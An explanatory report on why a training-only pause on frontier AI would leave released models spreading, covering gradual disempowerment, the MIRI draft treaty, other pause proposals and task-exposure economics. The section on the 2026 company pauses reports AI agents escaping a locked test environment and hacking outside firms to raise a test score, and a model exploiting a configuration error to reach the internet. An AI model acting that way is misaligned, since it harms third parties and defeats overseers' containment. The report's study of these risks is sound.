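# The Continued Spread of Released AI Models During a Pause in Frontier Training

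## Why stopping training does not stop the spread of AI

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence, and a pause on frontier AI is a proposed halt to training more capable ones. Most proposals are for a training-only pause, which would forbid companies to train anything stronger but leave the models they have already released on sale and in use. A deployment limit, by contrast, restricts where, how much or with what authority people may use an existing model. Firms and government offices tend to take years to adopt a new technology. Under a training-only pause, a ministry that had no use for AI when training stopped could install an existing model three years later without breaking any rule.

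Whether the continued spread of released models is a problem depends on which risk one is worried about. Much of the concern about advanced AI is that a future system will escape human control and suddenly take power, which it cannot do if nobody trains it. Another concern is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over so much work and so many decisions to AI, for ordinary reasons like cost and convenience, that they end up with little say over how their societies run. This risk comes from the use of AI, which continues after training stops.

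### What a finished model is

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between the model's simple processing units. Developers find the weights by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, describes training in stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In post-training, developers adapt this base model. They might train it further on a large collection of radiological images, or reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Post-training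 takes a moderate amount of computing power and a great deal of human labor.

Inference means running a trained model to produce an output, such as a travel itinerary or a decision on an insurance claim. It ordinarily leaves the model's weights unchanged. The file that stores the weights does not wear out, and copying it costs almost nothing, so the amount of work a model can do at once depends on how many chips and how much electricity its operators can find. A company could run the same model ten years from now on ten times as many machines.

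According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when models run. A ban on large pre-training runs would therefore not freeze what AI can do, and even if it did, the existing models would still exist.

A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can limit usage, revoke a customer's access or discontinue the model, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. A training-only pause does not require the developer to do any of this, and the developer has strong commercial reasons not to. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and has no control over the copies. Anyone who has a copy can modify it, build it into other software and pass it on. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release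 Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight release irreversible. Developers can watermark weights, and investigators can sometimes work out which base model a copy descends from. These techniques can only trace copies, not recall them, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that a determined user can defeat both.

Downloadable models are also not necessarily weak. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. One biology test is poor evidence about office work, but it suggests that the models no one could recall during a pause would include some close to the frontier.

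A halt to training would also free up chips for running existing models. A private investor's model of the stock market, *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), assumes that a two-year international pause from the start of 2028 cuts spending on training by 90%, and that cheaper computing power then increases demand for inference. In its middle case, revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry falls from $930 billion in 2027 to $911 billion in 2028, then rises to $1.22 trillion in 2029 while the pause is still in force. The investor calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary", and the figures are not reliable. It is still plausible that a company barred from spending its computing power on the next model would look for ways to sell more of the current one.

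### Invention and diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their account of AI on the gap between when a technology becomes possible and when people adopt it. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, illustrates this with an example from law. Creating the next version of a large language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. A training-only pause restricts only the first of these steps.

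Slides by Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the diffusion of AI into early adoption, such as individuals making simple apps, and adaptation, in which people and organisations change around the technology. Adaptation is harder because it often needs new workplace structures or new laws, and so the agreement of many parties. According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

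In an opposite case from the guide, "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, had been available for nearly a year, but hardly anyone was using them. Their use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a switcher that chose the kind of model automatically. GPT-5 was a new release, but the switcher was product design, which a training-only pause would not limit. Such a pause would also permit work like OpenAI's with the farm machinery maker John Deere. The guide describes OpenAI's engineers working with the company and directly with farmers on personalised recommendations for pesticide use. A developer with no new model to train would have more engineers available for this kind of work.

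### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Diffusion is also how people get the benefits of AI, and nothing in this account so far makes it a danger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that it could be one in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They say the economy, the state and culture respond to what people want for two reasons. The first is that people have explicit controls, such as votes and purchases. The second is that these systems have needed people in order to function, so they could not stray too far from what people would tolerate. A government that depends on clerks, soldiers and taxpayers, for example, has to keep most of them willing to work, serve and pay.

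As AI takes over labor and thinking, the need for people to do them shrinks. Explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, can weaken too, because a loss of influence in one area carries over into the others. Economic power shapes political decisions and cultural narratives, and changes in culture alter how people vote and spend. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become effectively irreversible without any AI system seizing power. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* makes the same point about ordinary people's leverage. Besides striking, rebelling or voting, people can be absent when there is work to do, but their absence matters only while somebody needs their work.

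In the discussion under Mowshowitz's essay, one commenter argued that obedient AI would prevent this if each system worked as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg. One of the paper's authors replied, while admitting uncertainty, that people whose AI representatives served them faithfully could still fail at problems that need collective action, such as an arms race among neighboring states. Their disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone involved gets smarter, and nobody has much evidence on that.

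Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. Relative disempowerment is a fall in people's share of influence compared with that of AI systems and the institutions that run on them. It can happen while living standards rise. People might be twice as rich as before but have a tenth as much say in what their economy produces. Absolute disempowerment is a fall in what people can secure for themselves, including, at the extreme, food and shelter. Relative disempowerment can come first and make absolute disempowerment more likely, since people with a very small share of influence depend on the continued goodwill of whoever or whatever holds the rest.

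Using AI does not automatically disempower people, who already delegate decisions to doctors, pension funds and thermostats and keep the ability to change their minds. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment: people must have lost the practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI, and must have no realistic means of regaining it. An office that uses AI throughout does not meet that standard, but it comes closer if nobody knows how to run it any other way.

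### A reason to halt AI, and a difficulty with it

*Stop AI Now*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, calls for an immediate halt to AI, partly because solving alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) may not be enough. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to halt AI even if no AI system ever turns on its makers. The essay adds that stopping gets harder every day as AI companies get richer, AI becomes more embedded in society and infrastructure, and the systems get smarter.

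A pause that only stops training would do more to prevent an AI takeover than to prevent AI from replacing people. If the takeover danger comes from a model that does not exist yet, not building it removes the danger for as long as the pause lasts. Replacement is harder to prevent this way because some of the AI systems that contribute to it are already in use and others are on sale. A training pause would do little about either.

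A supporter of the pause could reasonably reply that Kulveit and colleagues write about AI that keeps improving, and that Mowshowitz's baseline scenario involves systems far more capable than people. Models frozen at some earlier level might never make people dispensable, however widely they spread. Institutions would then still need human labor and judgment during a pause. Whether existing models could make people dispensable is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between kinds of work.

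There is also a dispute about where to intervene. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that benefits and risks arise at deployment, and that policy should concentrate there because the long process between capability and social impact offers many opportunities to intervene. Mowshowitz agrees that deployment is where people would lose control, but he argues that restricting it would take far more intrusive rules than preventing a system's development, because firms and nations compete and any that refuse a useful system fall behind. He may well be right about systems that do not exist yet, but it is too late to prevent the development of models that companies have already released, so the choice is between limiting their use and accepting it.

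### What the answer depends on

Three quantities decide how much influence people would lose during a training-only pause. A rough formula shows how they fit together:

$$L(t) = U \times s(t) \times c$$

Here $U$ is the unrealized automation potential, the share of work that existing models could do at acceptable quality and cost but that people still do. $s(t)$ is the fraction of that work that AI has taken over after $t$ years, and $c$ is the influence people lose per unit of work replaced. The formula is only an accounting device, and $c$ is unlikely to be constant, since losing the first tenth of a workforce probably reduces its bargaining power less than losing the last tenth. Still, if any of the three is close to zero, so is the loss. The main effect of a training-only pause is to keep $U$ from growing much.

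People who study AI disagree widely about $s(t)$. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40% of US employees report using AI at work, double the 2023 figure, and that rapid improvement in frontier models probably helps adoption. If so, a pause would also slow $s(t)$ somewhat. Others expect liability, regulatory approval and the slow reorganisation of workplaces to delay adoption whatever the models can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) contrasts this view with the case for rapid diffusion. $c$ can be above zero even where nobody loses a job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI, and that such teams could win because they are more efficient, even as their output drifts away from human values.

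An imaginary insurer's staff decide 100,000 claims a year. A month before a pause begins, the firm licenses a model that could decide 60,000 of them to its own standard and at lower cost, so $U$ is 0.6 from the start. The firm has to connect the model to its records, satisfy its lawyers and wait for staff to retire, so each year it shifts only another 10,000 of the annual claims to the model. The model decides 20,000 claims a year two years into the pause and all 60,000 after six years, although nobody has trained a new model. Without the pause, a stronger model might have been able to decide 90,000. But the firm would still have needed six years to reach 60,000, so the pause would have made no difference to it until then, unless the stronger model had also been quicker to install.

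How much influence people lose when the model decides the 60,000 claims depends on how the insurer organizes the work. It might keep experienced staff who review every refusal and have the authority to pay. Claimants could then still argue with a person, and the firm could take the work back if the model turned out to be unfair. Or it might let those staff go, send appeals to the same model, and have the model write the reports that the regulator reads. The model decides the same number of claims either way, but in the second case the firm has nobody left who could decide them instead.

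## What pause proposals stop and what they leave running

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the first widely noticed call for a pause in March 2023. Its open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. About 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no major lab paused. The letter raised concerns about jobs as well as control, and asked whether people should automate away even fulfilling work, but it proposed no limit on the use of GPT-4. It called on developers to spend the time making existing systems safer and more accurate, which would also have made those systems more useful to employers.

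In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement that has since gathered about 134,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The ban has no end date, but it is looser than the 2023 letter in that developers could keep training and selling stronger models that fell short of superintelligence.

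David Krueger, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter The Real AI, wants an indefinite global pause. He expects the US to stop first, then make a deal with China, with the rest of the world following. He argues that a pause by the US alone would last a few months, or at best a few years. Krueger thinks the risk that AI takes everyone's jobs would be reason enough to stop, even without any risk of extinction. He admits many details are still open. One reader took him to be proposing an agreement to dismantle the whole supply chain for computing hardware, and objected that society might lose the ability to advance its technology. If that is the plan, it would eventually affect released models too, because their operators could not replace chips that wore out.

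### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were worried that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's understanding or control, but they did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which would not have reduced either company's sales.

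Zvi Mowshowitz, who has also written about gradual disempowerment, endorsed it as well. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* he adds that the labs should move resources from raw capabilities into safety work. He expects this to lead to "greater AI diffusion and sales" and calls the result a win-win, but the extra diffusion is a drawback for anyone who fears that people will hand over too much to AI.

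Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says companies must slow how fast they improve their models, though he thought progress would still seem fast. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he did not mean halting training. He wanted outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, then common standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He hoped to gain a year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

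Amodei listed serious economic disruption among the risks of AI. Slower progress at the frontier would delay the part of that disruption caused by future models. In November he followed up with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In his reply, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, "leaving the economic and social impacts."

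The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. The table compares their draft with the other proposals.

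| Proposal | Training above a threshold | Post-training | Algorithm research | Chip production | Release of models already trained | Inference on released models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Stop above GPT-4's level for at least six months | Allowed, to improve existing systems | No ban | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Ban on superintelligence, without a computing threshold | No separate rule | No separate rule | No limit | No limit below superintelligence | No limit below superintelligence |
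| Krueger's global pause | Stop indefinitely | Details open | Details open | End it, on one reader's interpretation | Details open | Would shrink if chip production ended |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Ban above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Ban above $10^{23}$ FLOP | Ban or monitor general advances, allow applications | Allowed under monitoring, with possible caps | No limit below superintelligence | Allowed on monitored chips |
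| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | No limit yet, only tools for a later slowdown | No limit yet | No limit yet | No limit yet | No limit | No limit |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower gains, no halt | No separate rule | No ban | No general limit, but export controls against China | Outside evaluators check safeguards | No limit |

### Training limits in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would stop progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they propose limiting computing power instead. They describe their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

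The draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Several strong models of 2025 took more than that, including DeepSeek-V3 at about $3 \times 10^{24}$ and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at about $5 \times 10^{24}$. For a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could train below $10^{22}$ without asking. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost a total of about $500,000 in 2025, would reach $10^{22}$ in about a week and $10^{24}$ in two years.

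The coalition could exempt uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and the exemptions could cover training runs above the ban's threshold. A taxi driver could therefore lose work during the halt to a system trained after the halt began.

The draft sets a stricter limit for models created before the agreement. It counts any further training of them as post-training, and bans such runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, many of them open-weight. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using those, but they think governments can still stop people from making large changes to them.

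A common rule of thumb shows how much adaptation the limit would allow:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the training computation in FLOP, $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, $10^{22}$ FLOP is enough to train it on about 17 billion tokens. If the insurer that handles 100,000 claims a year keeps 5,000 tokens of text on each, it could train such a model on 33 years of its claims without asking an inspector. With permission, it could use $10^{23}$ FLOP and train on ten times as much text.

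The rule of thumb leaves out the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts and learns from the ones that succeed. Developers trying to make an old model much better at everything would probably reach the limit, but a company adapting one to its own paperwork would not. The limit also applies to each run separately, and the draft has no explicit rule for adding up a series of runs on the same model.

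### Chips, research and existing services

To enforce the training limits, the coalition would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, governments would bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities under monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would then check how the chips were being used.

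Much of this scheme is designed to let inference continue. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would leave a data center able to run models but unable to train large ones. Scher and colleagues cite running existing versions of ChatGPT as an example of a legitimate use. The operator would have to switch the chips off only if inspectors could not rule out prohibited activities.

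Access to chips also gives countries a reason to join. Members could keep buying and using chips under supervision, while the coalition would normally refuse to sell them to anyone else. Restricting ordinary inference as well would weaken that incentive.

Chip factories would keep running under similar supervision, but the coalition could cap their yearly output at a level that replaces old chips and allows "modest expansion for approved applications". The cap is meant to prevent a country from stockpiling chips, leaving the treaty and racing to superintelligence. As a side effect, it could slow the spread of AI more than anything else in the draft, because a shortage of chips would make inference expensive. The size of that effect would depend on how many chips existed when the treaty began, and that number is growing fast.

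Scher and colleagues would restrict research too, because better algorithms could make the training limits useless. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would match one that needed $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the start. The draft would ban or monitor work that makes general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of better AI chips.

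Research on particular applications would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities towards superintelligence. The draft gives industrial automation as an example, so manufacturers could spend the whole halt working out how to run their factories with fewer people.

### Unemployment and controls on inference

Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent an AI takeover, but they add that a halt would be an effective tool against mass unemployment caused by AI. They think people who do not worry about misaligned AI might support it for that reason. They offer little argument that a halt would protect jobs, and whether it would depends on how much work existing models could already take over. Elsewhere they say more modestly that governments would need years to deal with unemployment during a halt, and might make progress on it a condition for lifting the restrictions. On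 this view, a halt only gives governments time to act on unemployment.

Their argument about dangerous inference is more developed. They say a halt has to come before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. The same would apply to a model that could automate much of AI research, since it could find more efficient algorithms that make up for limits on hardware.

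Controls on inference would be more invasive than controls on training. An inspector can detect a large training run from the way chips communicate, but someone has to examine an existing model's work to tell whether it is designing a better training algorithm or summarizing a contract. AI companies already monitor their customers for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how complete that monitoring is.

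In August 2025 they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough for inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. But by September 2026, The Indian Express reported, Amodei believed companies were increasingly using AI systems to help build their successors. If he is right, a treaty signed now might need the inference controls the MIRI draft leaves out.

Even those controls would have little to do with displacement. Scher and colleagues propose them for models that could cause a catastrophe or automate AI research. A model that decides insurance claims does neither, and a government could monitor all its work for signs of danger while the model replaced the whole claims department.

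### Models trained but unreleased when a pause begins

A frontier developer often has models that it has trained but not yet put on sale. It may still be testing them, or waiting for a good moment to launch. A pause on training leaves the developer with these models, so whoever writes the rules has to decide what it may do with them.

The MIRI draft restricts training, and it bans deployment only for superintelligence. A company could finish a model the week before the treaty took effect and launch it months later. It could also train the model further, up to $10^{23}$ FLOP per run. If the company had planned much more post-training than that, the model might be worse than intended but still better than anything already on sale. The draft requires runs in progress above the limits to halt, but it has no separate rule for the partly trained weights.

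The insurer's licensed model could decide 60,000 claims a year, and a stronger one could decide 90,000. If the supplier had trained the stronger model before the pause, it could release that model two months into it. The unrealized automation potential would then rise from 60,000 to 90,000 claims a year, even though everyone had obeyed the ban on training. Announcing the pause's starting date in advance would make such cases more common, because developers would have a strong incentive to finish as many models as they could before then.

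Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, thinks research is unlikely to slow but has suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This would limit the spread of those capabilities for as long as companies withheld them, but it would also add to the stock of unreleased models. If governments later banned only training, the companies could release everything they had held back.

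A rule against launching new models during a pause would close this gap for customers. It would also need to cover the developer's own use, since an unreleased model can write the company's software or manage its data centers. Unreleased models can also do damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, one of the two models involved was still in development, according to the Russian magazine Profile (2026).

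### The company pauses of 2026

That break-in led to the first of OpenAI's pauses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training. He later said AI companies might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities.

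In August, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Profile. But it continued smaller training runs and tests to see how models behaved and whether new safeguards worked. Anthropic took a narrower step the same month, announcing that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

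OpenAI paused again on September 20, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This pause covered the training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found.

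OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on October 1, eleven days after stopping them, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. It announced this on October 23 and said it would now train its frontier models without internet access. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had meanwhile found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

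The September pause was stricter than the MIRI draft in some ways. It stopped reinforcement learning, which is usually a form of post-training, and the draft would allow post-training within limits. It also stopped internal inference, while the draft would let developers keep running their own models. Customers most likely carried on as before. The Straits Times, Asianet Newsable and The Hans India mention no interruption for them, though none gives usage figures for OpenAI's products during those eleven days.

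Usage figures from OpenAI's eleven-day pause would have been weak evidence about the effects of a global pause. Many firms take longer than that to approve a software contract. OpenAI always meant to restart, so it had no reason to move its chips and engineers permanently from training to sales, as it might in a pause of several years. Its competitors were free to keep training, and a customer who wanted a better model could expect one soon.

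Some firms put off large AI projects because they expect the next model to make this year's work obsolete. In a global pause, they might go ahead because there would be no better model to wait for. Other firms rush to adopt AI because they fear what their competitors will do with the next version, and a pause might lead them to adopt it more slowly. A few weeks at one company are not enough to tell which group is larger.

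## Estimates of automation potential from lists of work tasks

Nobody has measured unrealized automation potential, the work that existing models could take over but have not. Economists have estimated a related quantity, task exposure, from lists of what people do at work. Published estimates of the share of US work that AI could affect range from about a tenth to more than half, in large part because studies define "affect" differently.

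### How researchers calculate exposure

The main American studies start from O\*NET, a database that breaks about 800 occupations into tasks. One of its entries is "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies". Researchers rate each task for what a model can do with it. They then average the ratings for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of the working week:

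$$E = \sum_i h_i r_i$$

Here $E$ is the occupation's exposure, $h_i$ is the share of working time spent on task $i$, and $r_i$ is that task's rating, from 0 to 1. To get a national figure, researchers average across occupations, weighting each by its number of workers, hours or total pay.

Weighting work by hours or by pay can change the estimate a lot. Suppose an office has a clerk who earns $20 an hour and a manager who earns $60, both work the same hours, and AI could do 80% of the clerk's work and 20% of the manager's. AI could then do 50% of the office's work when weighted by hours, but 35% when weighted by pay.

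How the tasks are rated matters even more. Many studies use a scale from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time a person needs for it, 0.5 if that would also require other tools or software, and 0 otherwise. A task can therefore score 1 even if the model could never finish it without a person.

An invented paralegal with a 40-hour week shows how far the criterion moves the total.

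| Task | Hours a week | Can a model alone double the paralegal's speed? | Can a model with added software double it? | Can a model finish the task alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize documents | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft letters and forms | 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search case files and court records | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| Prepare bills | 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Interview clients | 6 | No | No | No |
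| Attend court | 4 | No | No | No |
| Total "yes" hours | | 16 (40%) | 30 (75%) | 10 (25%) |

Eloundou's scale gives half credit for the 14 hours that need added software, so it puts this paralegal's exposure at 57.5%. A headline writer could choose between 25%, 40%, 57.5% and 75% for the same person and model. Doubling her speed on the 30 hours counted in the 75% figure would save 15 hours, or 37.5% of her week, and her firm might use that time to take on more cases.

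### What AI could speed up and what people use it for

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published *Labor market impacts of AI*, which compares theoretical exposure with actual use. The paper uses Eloundou's ratings for theoretical exposure and records of what people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for actual use. A task counts towards its measure, called observed exposure, if a language model could in theory speed it up and enough work-related use of Claude involves it. Fully automated tasks get full weight, and tasks that people do together with Claude get half.

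In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Theoretical exposure in office and administrative work was 90%. Among individual occupations, computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, had no observed exposure because their tasks rarely appear in Claude's traffic.

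Massenkoff and McCrory then used the US government's Current Population Survey to look for effects on employment. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who had no observed exposure. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, unemployment had risen slightly more in the exposed group, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They think their method could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. It would have detected a white-collar recession that doubled unemployment in the exposed group from 3% to 6%, but could easily have missed the loss of a few jobs in every thousand.

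They did find a possible effect on young people. The rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this was barely statistically significant, and workers over 25 had no such decline. Some of the young people who didn't start these jobs might have stayed in their old ones or gone back to school. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found a 16% relative fall in employment for the same age group in exposed occupations.

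### Why the difference is not a count of replaceable jobs

The 94% and 33% figures for computer and mathematical work measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show that existing models could take over another 61% of that work. However, Fortune (2026) reported that adoption was just a fraction of what AI could theoretically do, and Anthropic describes its result in much the same way.

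The 94% figure is about speed, so it doesn't predict job losses. An employer whose programmers work twice as fast could dismiss half of them or ask for twice as much software. The 33% figure understates how much AI people already use, because it leaves out people who use models from companies other than Anthropic and gives only half weight to assisted work. If everyone in an occupation used Claude to assist with every task but automated none, observed exposure would be only 50%.

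The ratings also describe what language models could do in early 2023, and Massenkoff and McCrory say they could be updated. An update would change little for computer and mathematical work, which is already at 94%. It could matter a good deal in occupations with lower ratings, and some tasks that needed special software in 2023 may not need it now. The ratings still match where people use Claude. Only 3% of the use in Anthropic's records went to tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated 0, although people may not try a model on tasks they assume it cannot do.

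The effect of a pause depends on the reasons for the gap as much as on its size. Anthropic has not observed Claude authorizing drug refills, though Eloundou and colleagues gave that task the full score. Massenkoff and McCrory suggest that such tasks may be missing from observed use because of limits in the models, legal constraints, the need for particular software, or steps where a person has to check the result. A training-only pause would preserve most of the limits in the models, but firms and legislators could keep working on the other obstacles. Massenkoff and McCrory do not estimate how much of the gap each reason explains, so their study cannot be used to predict how far use would grow if training stopped.

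Even a correct count of automatable tasks would not measure how many jobs would be lost. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have argued that when the tasks in a job depend on each other, employment effects might appear only once AI can do all of them. Radiology is a common example of a job that has grown alongside AI. McKinsey's *Agents, robots, and us* reports that employment of radiologists rose by about 3% a year between 2017 and 2024, and that the Mayo Clinic has expanded its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 while using hundreds of AI models on images. BCG (2026) tries to allow for this by separately considering the potential for automation, whether AI replaces or assists workers, and how much demand could grow.

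Earlier lists of vulnerable jobs have a poor record. One well-known study judged that employers could move about a quarter of US jobs abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. Observed exposure may be a better predictor, since the government's projections of employment growth to 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10-point increase in exposure. Eloundou's ratings alone have no such relationship with the projections, which is a reason to be careful with any total based on theoretical speed-ups. The projections are only forecasts, though.

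### A calculation that holds the models fixed

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, calculated how much US productivity would grow if the whole economy adopted the AI models of the time over ten years and the models never improved. A training-only pause would produce roughly these conditions, with fixed models and growing use, so their calculation comes closer to estimating the effects of such a pause than any exposure figure does. They were not writing about a pause, however, and they expect models to keep improving rapidly.

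Anthropic researchers sampled 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai. For each one, they had Claude estimate how many hours a competent professional would have needed to do the work without AI and how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude. By these estimates, the work would have taken an average of about 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude cut that time by about 80%. The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports.

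Tamkin and McCrory matched the conversations to O\*NET tasks and took the median times for each task. They combined the tasks in this way:

$$G = \sum_i w_i \ln\left(\frac{T_i}{T_i'}\right)$$

$G$ is the total gain in labor productivity, $T_i$ is the time that task $i$ takes without AI, and $T_i'$ is the time it takes with AI. The weight $w_i$ is the task's share of all US wages, which equals the occupation's share of the national wage bill multiplied by the fraction of its time that goes to the task. Claude also estimated that fraction. It estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Tasks that did not appear in the sample added nothing to the total.

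The method relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small efficiency gain in one activity in a competitive economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. Spread over ten years, the total gain is 1.8% a year. US labor productivity has grown by about that much annually since 2019, so growth would double, and after ten years workers would produce about a fifth more than they otherwise would. Software developers account for 19% of the gain, while restaurants, construction and retail add little.

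The ten years are an assumption. If adoption took twenty, the same total would come to 0.9% a year.

The estimates of time are a more serious weakness, because Claude made them. Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, which is respectable given that Claude saw only a title and a short description. But the test covered only software tasks and only estimates of time without AI. They had no similar check on how long people spend when they work with Claude.

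The work also tends to continue after the conversation ends. The user may still have to check facts, fix mistakes and put the result into a usable form. Tamkin and McCrory told Claude to allow for reviewing and for relevant work outside the chat, but Claude could not observe that work.

A modest amount of checking would lower the estimate a lot. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, the saving is 80%, but another 18 minutes of checking would reduce it to 60%. The same reduction on every task would lower the formula's result from 1.8% to about 1.0% a year. Randomized trials of AI assistance have mostly found smaller savings than Claude estimated, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in some cases people took longer with AI. A uniform saving of 40% would lower the result to about 0.6% a year. Some of those trials may have found smaller savings because they used older models.

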